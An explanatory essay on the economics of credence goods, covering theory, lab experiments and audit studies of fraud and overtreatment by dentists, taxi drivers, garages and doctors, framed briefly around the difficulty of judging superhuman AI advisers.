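# Professionals whose expertise exceeds their clients' ability to judge them, and what their record implies for superhuman AI advisers

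## Why can a client not judge an expert's work, even afterwards?

Doctors, lawyers, auditors, financial advisers and car mechanics sell knowledge that their customers lack. The expert works out what the customer needs and, in most cases, also supplies it. Economists call the customer the principal, who delegates a task, and the expert the agent, who carries it out on the principal's behalf. Their relationship involves an information asymmetry, which means that one party knows more than the other. Here the agent knows more about what the job requires or what the customer actually got.

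In nearly every purchase, the seller knows more than the buyer. A baker knows far more about baking than the customers do, but this does them no harm because they can tell whether they like the bread. Clients of an expert often can't tell whether the work was good, even a year later.

### Search, experience and credence goods

The usual way of classifying goods by what buyers can judge comes from the economist Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated the qualities a buyer can check before paying from those that only show up in use. His follow-up article, *Advertising as Information*, gives the style of a dress as an example of a "search quality" and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an "experience quality". The distinction determines what power the buyer has over the seller. If an advertisement misdescribes a dress, the shopper can see this in the shop and not buy it. With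 bad tuna, the buyer finds out only after paying, and their main recourse is not to buy that brand again.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third class, the credence good. This is a good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, and so must take on trust. Neither of Nelson's two checks on sellers works well here. Inspection beforehand reveals little, and a threat to go elsewhere next time carries little weight when the buyer doesn't know whether the last job was any good.

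Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence goods" for two different situations. A shopper who buys organic vegetables knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it. A patient wants to be well but doesn't know which treatment that requires. Expert services are mainly like the patient's case, though clients often can't tell what they received either.

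The classes apply to individual qualities more than to whole products. A patient can see whether the surgeon was punctual and kind and whether the scar is neat, but not whether the operation was necessary. The classes also depend on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, noted that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case much of the problem disappears.

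### Why the result settles so little

A mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find the fault may as well repair it while it is open. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restated the 1973 argument as having two conditions: the client lacks the expertise to assess the need, and buying the diagnosis and the service together is cheaper. Buying them together makes the client's ignorance dangerous, because the person who tells the client how much to buy is also selling it. The client can pay a second expert to check, but this takes time and money, and can be prohibitively expensive when the diagnosis requires an invasive procedure.

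A client can't reliably judge an expert's work by its outcome, because outcomes have other causes. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, observed that recovery from disease is as unpredictable as disease itself, and that nobody has severe illnesses often enough to learn from experience. A person will have perhaps one hip replaced in a lifetime. Car repairs raise a milder version of the same difficulty. Kerschbamer and Sutter remarked that a properly repaired car may break down a few weeks later for some unrelated reason, or because the driver neglected it. The economist Winand Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gave the example of a wisdom tooth that hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything.

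So a bad result is weak evidence of bad work, and a good result is, if anything, even weaker evidence of good work. Emons points out that brake shoes a mechanic changes too early work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix is just as well as if it had been diseased. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagined a garage that replaces an engine when an adjustment would have done, and a customer who notices no difference. To know whether the work was necessary, the client would have to see what would have happened without it, which is impossible. A litigant who settles, for example, never finds out what the court would have awarded.

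According to Chiu and Karni, a customer can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. Customers can at least sometimes tell that an expert did too little, because the problem persists, but if the expert did more than was needed, the problem is gone and they are satisfied.

### Three ways to cheat the owner of one car

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking radiator. The owner doesn't know whether the whole radiator has failed, which is expensive to fix, or only its gasket, which is cheap.

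If the cooler has failed and the mechanic changes only the gasket, the car runs for a few days and then starts to leak again. This is undertreatment, providing too little to solve the client's problem. If only the gasket has failed and the mechanic fits a new cooler, the car runs well, but this is overtreatment, providing more than the client needs. If the mechanic correctly replaces only the gasket but bills for a new cooler, this is overcharging, billing for more than was provided.

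Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Undertreatment uses parts and labour for almost no benefit, and overtreatment costs more than the extra work is worth to the owner. In the short run, overcharging only transfers money from the owner to the garage. It does harm later, when owners who expect to be overcharged put off repairs, pay for several opinions or stop going to garages.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer opened their article with an old piece of advice for car owners: ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. A mechanic who has to produce an old cooler can't easily charge for a replacement that never happened, and an owner who knows what a broken cooler looks like can also check for overtreatment. But as Kerschbamer and Sutter observed, a garage has plenty of old parts from other people's cars. In medicine the equivalent check is often impossible. A patient can't tell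 whether an infusion contains the right chemicals, and the only way to verify the quality of a breast implant is usually to remove it. In formal models, whether prices and competition can keep the expert honest anyway depends on exactly what the client can check.

### Arrow's explanation of medical ethics and licences

Arrow's article, published a decade before the term "credence good" was coined, is the most influential account of how societies deal with clients' inability to judge experts' work. Forty years after it appeared, Savedoff, writing for the World Health Organization, credited it with creating the discipline of health economics.

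Arrow began with the ways medicine differs from an ordinary market. American physicians of the time needed a licence to practise, and they hardly advertised or competed openly on price. People expected doctors to advise on further treatment without regard to their own income, and to certify illness truthfully even when a lie would please the customer. Only about 3 per cent of hospital beds in 1958 were in profit-making hospitals.

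Arrow thought uncertainty was the main cause of this, though some economists saw much of it as cartel behavior. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets had attributed physicians' higher incomes to restricted entry, and Reuben Kessel had argued that charging richer patients more amounted to a collective monopoly.

The argument starts with a sick person who would like insurance against the treatment not working, for instance by paying the doctor according to the benefit. The patient would then pay only for results, so he wouldn't care how much more the doctor knew. Hardly anyone sells that insurance. Doctors may not want to carry the risk, and an insurer who sees only the result can't tell avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. Without it, the patient looks for some guarantee that the doctor is at least using the knowledge well, but he can't enforce this by inspecting the work because he doesn't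 know enough to judge it. Buying information is difficult in general, because a buyer who knew enough to value it would already have it.

Arrow argues that patients who can't judge their care rely on trusting the doctor to meet a social obligation to give the best care available. That obligation becomes part of what the doctor sells, even though the patient can't examine it. To make the promise believable, doctors have to avoid acting, or at least appearing to act, like people out to maximise their income. As Arrow writes, "The very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations." Licensing also reduces the patient's uncertainty about quality by keeping untrained people out of the profession, so that he doesn't have to tell competent doctors from quacks himself.

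Arrow thought these arrangements had drawbacks and worked imperfectly. Licensing puts expensive physicians on tasks that people with less training could do, and Arrow passed on Kessel's remark that a licence guarantees a doctor's training but not that the doctor keeps up as medicine changes. The trust relation also leads a doctor who wants to be safe from any charge of disloyalty to give whatever treatment currently counts as best, because economising on quality, even to save the patient money, may look like a betrayal. Such a norm protects patients from too little care much better than from too much.

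The argument also has a gap. Even if patients would benefit from licensing, it may not have come about for their sake, since doctors who wanted less competition would have pushed for much the same laws. Arrow conceded that existing physicians gain from restricted entry, but replied that the public pressure behind the laws "must come from deeper causes". That may well be right, but Arrow gave no evidence for it. The article, which Arrow called exploratory and tentative, explains why a society of patients who can't judge their doctors might want ethical codes and licences. Finding out how well the codes and licences work would take data. Arrow added that all professions share some of these properties, with medicine as an extreme case.

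### Lying, getting it wrong, and believing what pays

Suppose a financial adviser recommends an expensive fund that turns out to be a poor choice. The adviser may have known it was poor and wanted the commission, or may have had nothing to gain and misjudged it. Or the adviser may sincerely think the fund is excellent, but would rate it much lower if it paid no commission. The client hears the same advice in the same confident tone in all three cases, and so cannot tell from the advice which one is true.

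Only the first of these is strictly fraud. Karni (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defined fraud as an agent misrepresenting his information to steer the principal into a choice that a properly informed principal would not make. An expert who passes on a false belief in good faith does not misrepresent his information.

Economists give honest error less attention than it deserves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside the possibility that experts differ in skill, or put too little effort into the diagnosis, because they consider such problems less specific to credence goods, though not less important. I think too little effort is hard to classify as either honest error or cheating, since a doctor who rushes an examination may sincerely believe the conclusion he reports but has still, in a sense, cheated the patient.

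Some good experimental evidence supports the third possibility. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend investments when they had an incentive of their own, and varied when the advisers learned of it. Advisers who knew about the incentive before they evaluated the investments gave biased advice more often than those who learned of it after privately making up their minds. If the advisers had simply been lying for money, the order should have made little difference, because both groups knew the same things when they gave their advice. Learning of the incentive first also changed what the advisers themselves believed and preferred. The bias persisted when they had only a slim justification for it, but disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification.

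*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal portfolios of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. Most of the advisers traded too often, chased past returns and bought expensive actively managed funds with their own money, and they earned net returns of about −3 per cent a year, much like their clients. This is strong evidence that they believed their own advice, because a cynical adviser would sell clients the costly funds and privately hold cheap ones. It is much weaker evidence that commissions caused the belief, since advisers may have picked it up in training, or firms may prefer to hire people who already hold it.

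Researchers often can't tell these cases apart either. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer described a Swiss experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and the experimenters classed every recommendation of treatment as fraudulent. Some of the dentists who recommended treatment may have been lying, but a recommendation alone doesn't show which ones. The same review described a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services more readily than other participants, possibly because of habits learned on the job.

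The difference between dishonesty, error and sincere bias matters mostly for remedies. The threat of punishment may deter a liar but does little for someone who is doing their honest best. A second opinion can catch an individual mistake, but a colleague with the same training and pay may share the same convenient belief. The evidence below, from medicine, finance, law and auditing, is therefore sorted by which of the three it can establish. Quite often it can establish only that the advice was bad and that the adviser profited from it.

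Writers on AI cite the professions because AI advisers may become more expert in some fields than any human who could judge them. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another, but no human could give an equally expert second opinion on the advice of such an AI. People disagree about how reassuring the record of the professions is in that case.

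## When does theory predict that experts will be honest?

In theory, experts can be honest even when clients can't judge their work. In 2006 Dulleck and Kerschbamer built what became the standard model of a market for expert services, because earlier models had given contradictory answers about fraud. Their main result is that experts who care only about money will still treat everyone correctly if clients are all alike, every client stays for treatment after the diagnosis, and the market has either verifiability or liability. Verifiability means the client can see which treatment he got, though not whether he needed it. Liability means the expert must solve the client's problem.

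### The game

Each client has a problem that is either minor or major, and he doesn't know which. Experts first post a price for a minor treatment, which solves only minor problems, and a price for a major treatment, which solves both kinds. The client sees the prices and either picks an expert or stays out of the market. If he picks one, she diagnoses the problem, chooses a treatment and charges him one of her posted prices.

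Experimenters often make a solved problem worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one worth nothing, and he pays either way. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major one costs her 6. The two problems are equally likely, and a client who stays out of the market gets 1.6. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) has AI agents play this game and works out what self-interested players should do when four experts compete for four clients. Prices are whole numbers, and an expert who attracts no clients earns nothing.

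Honest treatment costs an average of (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 and always produces 10, so the expert and client can share an average gain of 6.

**No rules.** Once a client comes in, the expert does best by giving him the minor treatment and charging the higher of her two prices. Clients expect this, and the minor treatment solves the problem only half the time, so at a price of p a client expects to earn ½ × 10 − p = 5 − p. That beats 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. Experts undercut each other until they reach the lowest whole-number price that leaves a profit, which is also 3. The client earns 5 − 3 = 2 on average and the expert earns 3 − 2 = 1. Half of the possible gain is lost, because clients with major problems pay for a treatment that does nothing for them.

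An expert can't escape this by promising to be honest. Honest treatment at a price of 5 would leave her with 1 and the client with 5, which is more than he gets now. But once he accepts that price, she makes 3 by giving the minor treatment and loses 1 by giving the major one. He expects the minor treatment, which would leave him with nothing on average, so he doesn't come.

**Verifiability.** Now the expert must charge the price of the treatment she actually gave. Her incentive depends on the markup, which is the price minus the cost:

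- If the markup is higher on the major treatment, she gives it to everyone. The lowest profitable price is 7, and the client earns 10 − 7 = 3.
- If the markup is higher on the minor treatment, everyone gets that. The lowest profitable price is 3, and the client earns 5 − 3 = 2.
- If she charges 3 and 7, she makes 1 on either treatment and gains nothing by lying. The client pays 5 on average and earns 10 − 5 = 5.

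Clients can see the prices and work out what each expert will do, so they go to the one who charges the same markup on every service. Her competitors have to copy her or lose their clients. In this case the expert loses no money by being honest, and clients can tell from her prices alone that they can trust her.

Under **liability**, the expert must solve the problem, but the client can't see how she did it. She gives the major treatment when he needs it. When he doesn't, she gives the minor one and bills him for the major one, because the major treatment would cost her 4 more and bring in no extra money. The client therefore always pays the higher price, which competition pushes down to 5, so he earns 10 − 5 = 5. The expert makes 5 − 2 = 3 on a minor problem and 5 − 6 = −1 on a major one, which averages out at 1.

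| Rule | Prices (minor, major) | What the expert does | Client earns | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any, 3 | Undertreats and overcharges | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 3, 7 | Treats and charges honestly | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | any, 5 | Treats correctly, overcharges for minor problems | 5 | 1 |

Under liability, overcharging works like insurance, because everyone pays 5 and people with minor problems subsidise those with major ones. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggested this could explain why some experts charge a flat fee, as American health plans do when they provide care for a fixed amount per member. They also saw signs of equal markups in garages that charge the same hourly rate for every job.

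The experts here would be honest even without competition. Under verifiability, a single expert would charge 6 and 10, make 4 on either treatment and leave the client with 10 − 8 = 2, just enough to bring him in. She would take most of the gain but still treat him correctly.

The other two conditions matter more. If clients can cheaply get a second opinion, liable experts can't sustain a flat fee, because a rival can offer only the minor treatment at a lower price and take the clients who need nothing more. Experts then specialise, and some clients pay for two diagnoses. If clients differ in how likely they are to have a major problem, a single expert with verifiable treatments may offer two price lists. Low-risk clients pay for a proper diagnosis, while high-risk clients get the major treatment at a bargain price whether or not they need it.

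### Why equal markups are fragile

At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns a profit of 1 whichever treatment she gives, so she has no financial reason either to cheat or to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assumed that an indifferent expert gives the right treatment and that everyone knows this. Without that assumption, the model also has equilibria in which clients believe that experts with equal markups will mistreat them, and so avoid those experts. Dulleck and Kerschbamer thought such beliefs implausible, since even slight guilt would tip an indifferent expert towards honesty. This is reasonable, but slight envy or spite would tip her towards cheating.

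The markups also have to be exactly equal. At prices of 3 and 8, the expert makes 2 on the major treatment, which is more than she makes on the minor one, so she gives the major treatment to everybody. Clients can notice the difference in markups only if they know what each treatment costs her. Most people don't know what their dentist pays for a crown, for example, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer admitted that such knowledge was a very strong assumption.

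Finally, diagnosis in the basic example takes no time or effort and is always correct. Suppose instead that a proper examination takes the expert some time and that the client can't tell whether she did it. With equal markups she earns the same from either treatment, so she has no financial reason to find out which one he needs. A selfish expert would skip the examination even if it took very little effort.

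### What happened when people played the game

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested the model on 936 students in Austria. They used the same values and costs, but sellers as well as clients got 1.6 for each round in which they didn't trade. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four clients, kept the same role throughout, and earned about 14 euros each. The experimenters created 16 versions of the game by switching on or off liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and the client's ability to recognise a seller from earlier rounds.

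In the simplest versions, where the computer assigned each client a seller at random, theory predicts no trade without rules. Clients would pay at most 3, which would leave a cheating seller with 1, less than the 1.6 she gets by not trading. Either protection alone should bring every client into the market and get every problem solved correctly. With competing sellers, clients should end up with about 2 without rules and 5 with either protection, close to the worked example.

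| Rule and market | Clients who traded | Major problems undertreated | Minor problems overcharged | Client's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, assigned seller | 45% | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| None, competing sellers | 73% | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| Verifiability, assigned seller | 50% | 60% | impossible | 1.06 |
| Verifiability, competing sellers | 88% | 53% | impossible | 2.18 |
| Liability, assigned seller | 82% | impossible | 75% | 2.12 |
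| Liability, competing sellers | 99% | impossible | 70% | 4.56 |

Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicts, and adding verifiability to it made little difference. Verifiability alone had no measurable benefit for clients who were assigned a seller. Like clients with no protection, they earned less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out of the market. Verifiability helped somewhat more when sellers competed, but clients still earned less than half of what the model predicts.

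Sellers without rules were also more honest than the model predicts. When clients were assigned a seller and had no protection, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they could have made more money by cheating. Letting clients recognise their sellers increased trade and reduced overcharging in this setting, but undertreatment stayed about the same.

### Why liability worked and verifiability mostly didn't

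The immediate reason is that sellers rarely posted equal markups, which appeared in only about 4 per cent of the price pairs under verifiability with assigned sellers. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which looks fair because, if the seller is honest, the average price is 7, her average cost is 4, and both sides earn 3 on average. Clients often accepted these prices, even though they reward the seller for undertreating by earning her 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one.

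Even when sellers posted equal markups, they gave the major treatment in about 40 per cent of the cases where the client had a minor problem. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which earn the seller 2 either way. A client with a minor problem ends up with 6 if she treats him honestly and 2 if she overtreats him. A seller who dislikes being worse off than her client can therefore overtreat him to close the gap, without losing any money herself.

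So few sellers posted equal markups that the 40 per cent can rest on only a handful of sales. But in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) ran new experiments to identify what individual sellers cared about, and the results strongly supported this explanation. Sellers differed a lot, with some caring about the total gain, some about equality and some only about their own money. Equal markups make all sellers behave well only if they are all selfish and are honest when cheating would earn them nothing extra.

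The effect of liability doesn't depend on sellers' motives in this way. Even an envious seller has to solve the problem. She can do unnecessary work, but that costs her 4 and doesn't hurt the client, who pays the higher price either way. A generous seller can charge less, and some did, so overcharging came to 75 per cent instead of the predicted 100.

Clients' reactions probably helped too, because clients could notice undertreatment but not overcharging. Where undertreatment was possible, 57 per cent of clients traded in the next round after a successful treatment, compared with 32 per cent after an undertreatment.

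Dulleck and Kerschbamer had relayed the advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the boot. After the 2011 results, they and Sutter concluded that this couldn't be an effective remedy.

The experiment's support for liability needs some caution because the computer enforced liability perfectly, by removing the option to undertreat. A real client has to prove that the expert failed, and as the experimenters pointed out, a court can't easily establish whether someone is still in pain. The outcome may also depend on what the client did. The experiment is good evidence that guaranteed results would protect clients, but it doesn't measure how close malpractice law comes to guaranteeing them.

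### When the expert may be wrong

Overtreatment was rare in most versions of the 2011 game, though it seems to be a major problem in medicine. The experimenters thought imperfect diagnosis might partly explain the difference. A doctor who isn't sure what a patient has and could be sued for undertreatment is safer overtreating.

Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, tested this with 576 students. Clients could see which treatment they got, and an expert whose minor treatment failed had to pay the client 50. The minor treatment cost the expert 20 and sold for 60. The major one cost the expert 60. In the equal-markup version it sold for 100, so the expert made 40 on either treatment. Four in ten problems were major.

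With a perfect diagnosis, these prices should make every expert honest. Now suppose the diagnosis is right only 70 per cent of the time and indicates a minor problem. The chance that the problem is really major is 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7), or about 22 per cent. Expected compensation of 11 then cuts the expert's profit on the minor treatment from 40 to 29. With equal markups, the major treatment still earns 40, so a selfish expert overtreats by giving it to everyone. Cutting the major price to 80 restores honesty, because she then earns only 20 on the major treatment and does better by following the diagnosis.

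The experiment found the predicted effect, but it was small. Averaged over all prices, experts followed a perfect diagnosis 76.8 per cent of the time and one that was 70 per cent accurate 70.4 per cent of the time. Some of those who ignored the less accurate diagnosis may have been cautious on the client's behalf, since following it is only slightly better for expert and client combined than always giving the major treatment.

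In another version, experts chose how accurate a diagnosis to buy. A perfect one cost them 10, less than it added to the combined earnings of expert and client, but they bought it only 14 per cent of the time. In 18 per cent of cases they paid nothing and worked with a signal no better than a coin toss.

### When lying has a cost

The basic model assumes that lying costs the expert nothing. In *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) gave each expert a private cost of lying, a kind of guilt, that varies from person to person. Their experts are liable, so they have to solve the problem, but they can call a mild case severe and charge more. An expert lies if the difference between the high and low prices is larger than her cost of lying.

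That gap depends on what clients believe, because in this model they turn down offers that give the expert too large a share. It equals η × q × (c_H − c_L), where η measures how much clients dislike coming out worse than the expert, q is the chance that an expert who recommends the expensive treatment really provides it, and c_H − c_L is the difference in cost between the two treatments. Lying is therefore partly self-limiting, because it lowers q. If a third of cases are severe, q falls from 1 when nobody lies to one third when every expert with a mild case lies, and the gain from lying shrinks with it.

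In this model, diagnostic error should lead more experts to lie. An expert who honestly mistakes a mild case for a severe one does provide the expensive treatment. Her mistakes make expensive recommendations more believable, which raises the price that liars can charge.

The 220 students who played this game didn't behave as predicted. Experts exaggerated a little over two thirds of mild cases, whether or not diagnoses were perfect. In most of these cases they provided only the cheap treatment and charged about 64 for it on average, compared with 43 when they told the truth. Only about 6 per cent of experts never lied. With 110 students playing experts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of diagnostic error, but it leaves little doubt that most of them would lie for money when liability ensured that the client's problem was solved.

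The 2011 players behaved similarly. Without rules, assigned sellers overcharged for 88 per cent of minor problems but undertreated only 53 per cent of major ones, although undertreating saved them 4 each time. A plausible explanation is that many people are willing to overcharge but hesitate to leave a client's problem unsolved when they could have solved it.

### When the client can come back

In the worked example, each sale happens once, but in practice a driver whose car still won't start has to decide whether to go back to the same garage. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models this choice in a market with both honest and opportunistic experts, where the serious treatment is more profitable and finding a new expert costs more than returning to the old one.

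An opportunistic expert in this model may overtreat minor problems and undertreat serious ones, whereas no expert in earlier models did both. Undertreatment brings her more business. The client readily accepts a cheap repair, and when it fails he returns to her because that is easier than starting again elsewhere. She then sells him the expensive repair he needed from the start. In the basic game, undertreatment is the only kind of cheating clients can detect, because the treatment fails, but here the failure looks like an ordinary unsuccessful first attempt.

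In the model Xu and colleagues study, clients can become worse off as the share of honest experts rises. When most experts are honest, clients accept recommendations more readily and search less, which makes cheating more profitable for the remaining opportunists. Better diagnostic skill can also increase deliberate undertreatment, while giving experts access to the client's diagnosis history tends to reduce it. Xu and colleagues didn't test these results on real clients.

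## How often do experts exploit clients in field tests?

Students paid a few euros to play experts in a lab may not behave like practicing dentists, so researchers use audit studies to see what working professionals do. In an audit study, a trained person poses as a client and brings an expert a problem whose correct solution the researchers already know, then records what the expert recommends, does and charges.

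The results vary widely. German garages billed for nonexistent repairs in under 5 per cent of visits, dentists in Zurich recommended unnecessary fillings in 28 per cent, and doctors in Johannesburg gave a patient with a simple cough at least one unnecessary drug in 99 per cent.

### Why send a fake client?

Medical records rely on the doctor's own diagnosis, so if a doctor mistakes a viral cough for a bacterial one and prescribes an antibiotic, the record shows the right drug for a bacterial infection. Lagarde and Blaauw (2022), in *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, cite South African insurance claims in which doctors prescribed antibiotics to 53 per cent of the patients they had diagnosed with acute bronchitis. When they sent actors to describe textbook symptoms of viral bronchitis to doctors in Johannesburg, the doctors prescribed antibiotics to 71 per cent of them. The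 doctors and patients in the two samples differed in other ways, but some of the gap may come from doctors who recorded a diagnosis that fitted the drug.

Audits also let researchers change one thing at a time. For example, the same man can describe the same problem to every expert, wearing a suit on some visits and cheap clothes on others. If the researchers choose at random which experts see him in the suit, any difference in the advice beyond chance must come from his appearance.

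The method only suits problems that stay the same for months, are harmless to examine and have an agreed right answer. Researchers can't repeatedly stage hip replacements or lawsuits, so they have tested experts on early tooth decay, coughs, taxi rides and loose exhausts, where the sums are small and the client can walk away. A surgeon or litigator with much more to gain might behave worse, or might be more careful because more people are watching.

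### One patient, 180 dentists

In 2016, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich (*Health Services as Credence Goods*, 2017). He had a spot of decay between two teeth, and it had not gone through the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, a dentist should leave such a spot alone and check it again in a year. Four dentists who advised the researchers each independently agreed. The man brought the same x-ray to every visit.

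Fifty of the 180 dentists recommended at least one filling, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). If the test patient had accepted every proposal, he would have spent an average of about 149 francs per visit on unnecessary fillings, compared with 93 francs for the check-up.

The 28 per cent is the chance that a dentist will recommend a filling to a patient who doesn't need one. A patient who has received that recommendation wants to know how likely the filling is to be unnecessary, which also depends on how many patients need one. Suppose dentists always spot a real need. If 50 out of 100 patients need a filling, dentists will also recommend one to 14 who don't, so about 22 per cent of the recommendations are unnecessary. If only 10 need one, dentists will also recommend one to about 25 who don't, and roughly 70 per cent of the recommendations are unnecessary.

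The researchers varied how rich the patient looked. On half the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. On the others he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student on an internship. The researchers also varied whether he mentioned having uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and said he was waiting for a reply.

| | Ordinary visit | Second opinion on its way |
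|---|---|---|
| Looked poorer | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Looked richer | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

On ordinary visits, dentists sold more to poorer patients than to richer ones. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may identify with patients of their own class, or hope to keep rich ones for years. One of the researchers' advisers thought a dentist might fill a poorer patient's tooth early because the patient seemed less likely to come back for check-ups, which would be misplaced care. The difference amounts to eight visits, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

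The prospect of a second opinion had no statistically significant effect, but dentists billed slightly more for the diagnosis when the patient mentioned the website, partly because they added more items that the case didn't require.

Dentists with shorter waiting times recommended more fillings. Those who recommended one could have seen the patient after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest. This fits the idea that dentists fill empty hours with unnecessary work, although bad dentists may also have fewer patients. The number of other dentists nearby made no difference. Swiss law requires practices to display their price level. Most did not, but dentists in those that did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend an unnecessary filling.

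### Taxi rides in Athens

A dentist who recommends an unnecessary filling may have misread the x-ray. A taxi driver who takes a long way round has much less of an excuse, which is why Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, chose taxis. Their assistants took 348 rides in Athens with hidden GPS loggers. They travelled in threes, leaving the same stand for the same destination a minute or two apart, so that traffic and weather were the same for all three:

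- A "local" named the destination in Greek and said nothing else.
- A "non-local" asked in Greek whether the driver knew the place, and explained that he wasn't familiar with the city.
- A "foreigner" said the same thing as the non-local, but in English.

Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a Greek visitor to Athens probably knows the tariff but not the streets, while a foreigner knows neither. Drivers took Greek visitors and foreigners on longer detours than locals, with no significant difference between the two groups. But they overcharged 23 per cent of foreigners and only 6 per cent of Greeks, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter, usually by applying the wrong tariff or inventing a surcharge.

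This is some of the best evidence that experts exploit whatever a particular client doesn't know. Its one weakness, which Kerschbamer and Sutter concede, is that some drivers may simply have been more willing to cheat foreigners.

The amounts were small. Overcharging added about 3 euros to a fare and detours less than 1 euro on average. Most drivers charged even foreigners correctly, although they would have kept all the extra money and were unlikely to see the passenger again.

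A passenger's apparent wealth turned out not to matter much. In an early version of the same paper, based on 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) reported that drivers seemed to cheat richer-looking passengers more. With twice as many rides, the researchers no longer found an effect. The status result from the Zurich dentists comes from 180 visits, only half of them ordinary, which is another reason to treat it cautiously.

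### When somebody else pays

Economists have long worried that people with insurance ask for too much because they don't pay for it, a problem called moral hazard. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, studied how sellers respond to such clients. An expert who expects the client not to care about the price may charge more or do more, even if the client asks for nothing extra, an effect they call second-degree moral hazard. Ordinary spending data can't separate the two kinds of moral hazard, because both lead to higher bills for people with better coverage. In an audit, the researchers script what the client says, so any difference in the bills must come from the expert.

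A later experiment also used taxis in Athens. Every passenger said he or she was new to the city and asked for a receipt, and half added that their employer would reimburse them. In the first 256 rides, drivers were about 13 per cent more likely to overcharge the reimbursed passengers than the others. They were no more likely to take detours, probably because a detour wastes the passenger's time whoever pays. Quartz's *Don't ask for a receipt* reports that over the full 400 rides, overcharging was 17 per cent more likely and fares were 7 per cent higher for reimbursed passengers.

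Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter ran a similar test on computer repair shops in Austria in 2016, telling some shops that an insurer would cover the bill. Those shops charged significantly more. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, most of the fraud was billing for hours that nobody had worked, though shops also replaced some parts unnecessarily.

Fangwen Lu's 2014 study of Chinese hospitals goes further by separating the effect of insurance from the effect of the doctor's profit. Testers asked for a prescription for an absent family member. They varied whether they said the relative was insured, and whether they planned to buy the drugs at the hospital, where the doctor would get a share of the money, or elsewhere. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' summary, doctors wrote significantly more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when they stood to receive a kickback.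 If doctors had simply wanted insured patients to have better drugs, they would have prescribed the more expensive ones wherever the drugs were to be bought.

### Garages

Henry Schneider took a car to American garages undercover and reported in 2012 that more than half of the repairs they carried out were unnecessary. Mechanics also missed problems that needed fixing. Like the dentists, garages with more free capacity recommended more repairs, and the prospect of a returning customer didn't make them more reliable. Garages charged for work they hadn't done on only 3 of the 51 visits, overcharging by about $32 each time.

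*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used garage tests by the German automobile club. The club's engineers gave each car the same five faults, such as a loose exhaust and a dead number-plate lamp, and sent it in for an inspection. Six of 134 garages (4.5 per cent) billed for repairs they had not carried out. The real rate may be higher, because the test would not have detected a garage that charged too much for a genuine repair.

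Three of the six were in financial trouble, compared with 12 per cent of the honest garages. The six also had fewer competitors nearby and found fewer of the planted faults. These differences are plausible, but six garages are far too few to establish what causes fraud.

Incompetence seems to have been a bigger problem than fraud. The average garage found only 4.2 of the five faults, even though all five were on the carmakers' inspection lists. A customer was much more likely to leave with an undiscovered fault than to be billed for an invented repair.

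### Drugs for a cough

In two studies, published in 2011 and 2014, Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and their colleagues sent students with the same flu-like complaint to doctors in Chinese hospitals, who earned money from the drugs they prescribed. About 64 per cent of the students received antibiotics. When students showed the doctor that they knew when antibiotics were inappropriate, the rate fell to 39 per cent.

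The doctors in Lagarde and Blaauw's South African experiment had the opposite incentive. They charged a flat fee that included any drugs they handed out, so they paid for unnecessary drugs themselves. The fee averaged about 412 rand, and the drugs for an ordinary visit were worth about 101 rand.

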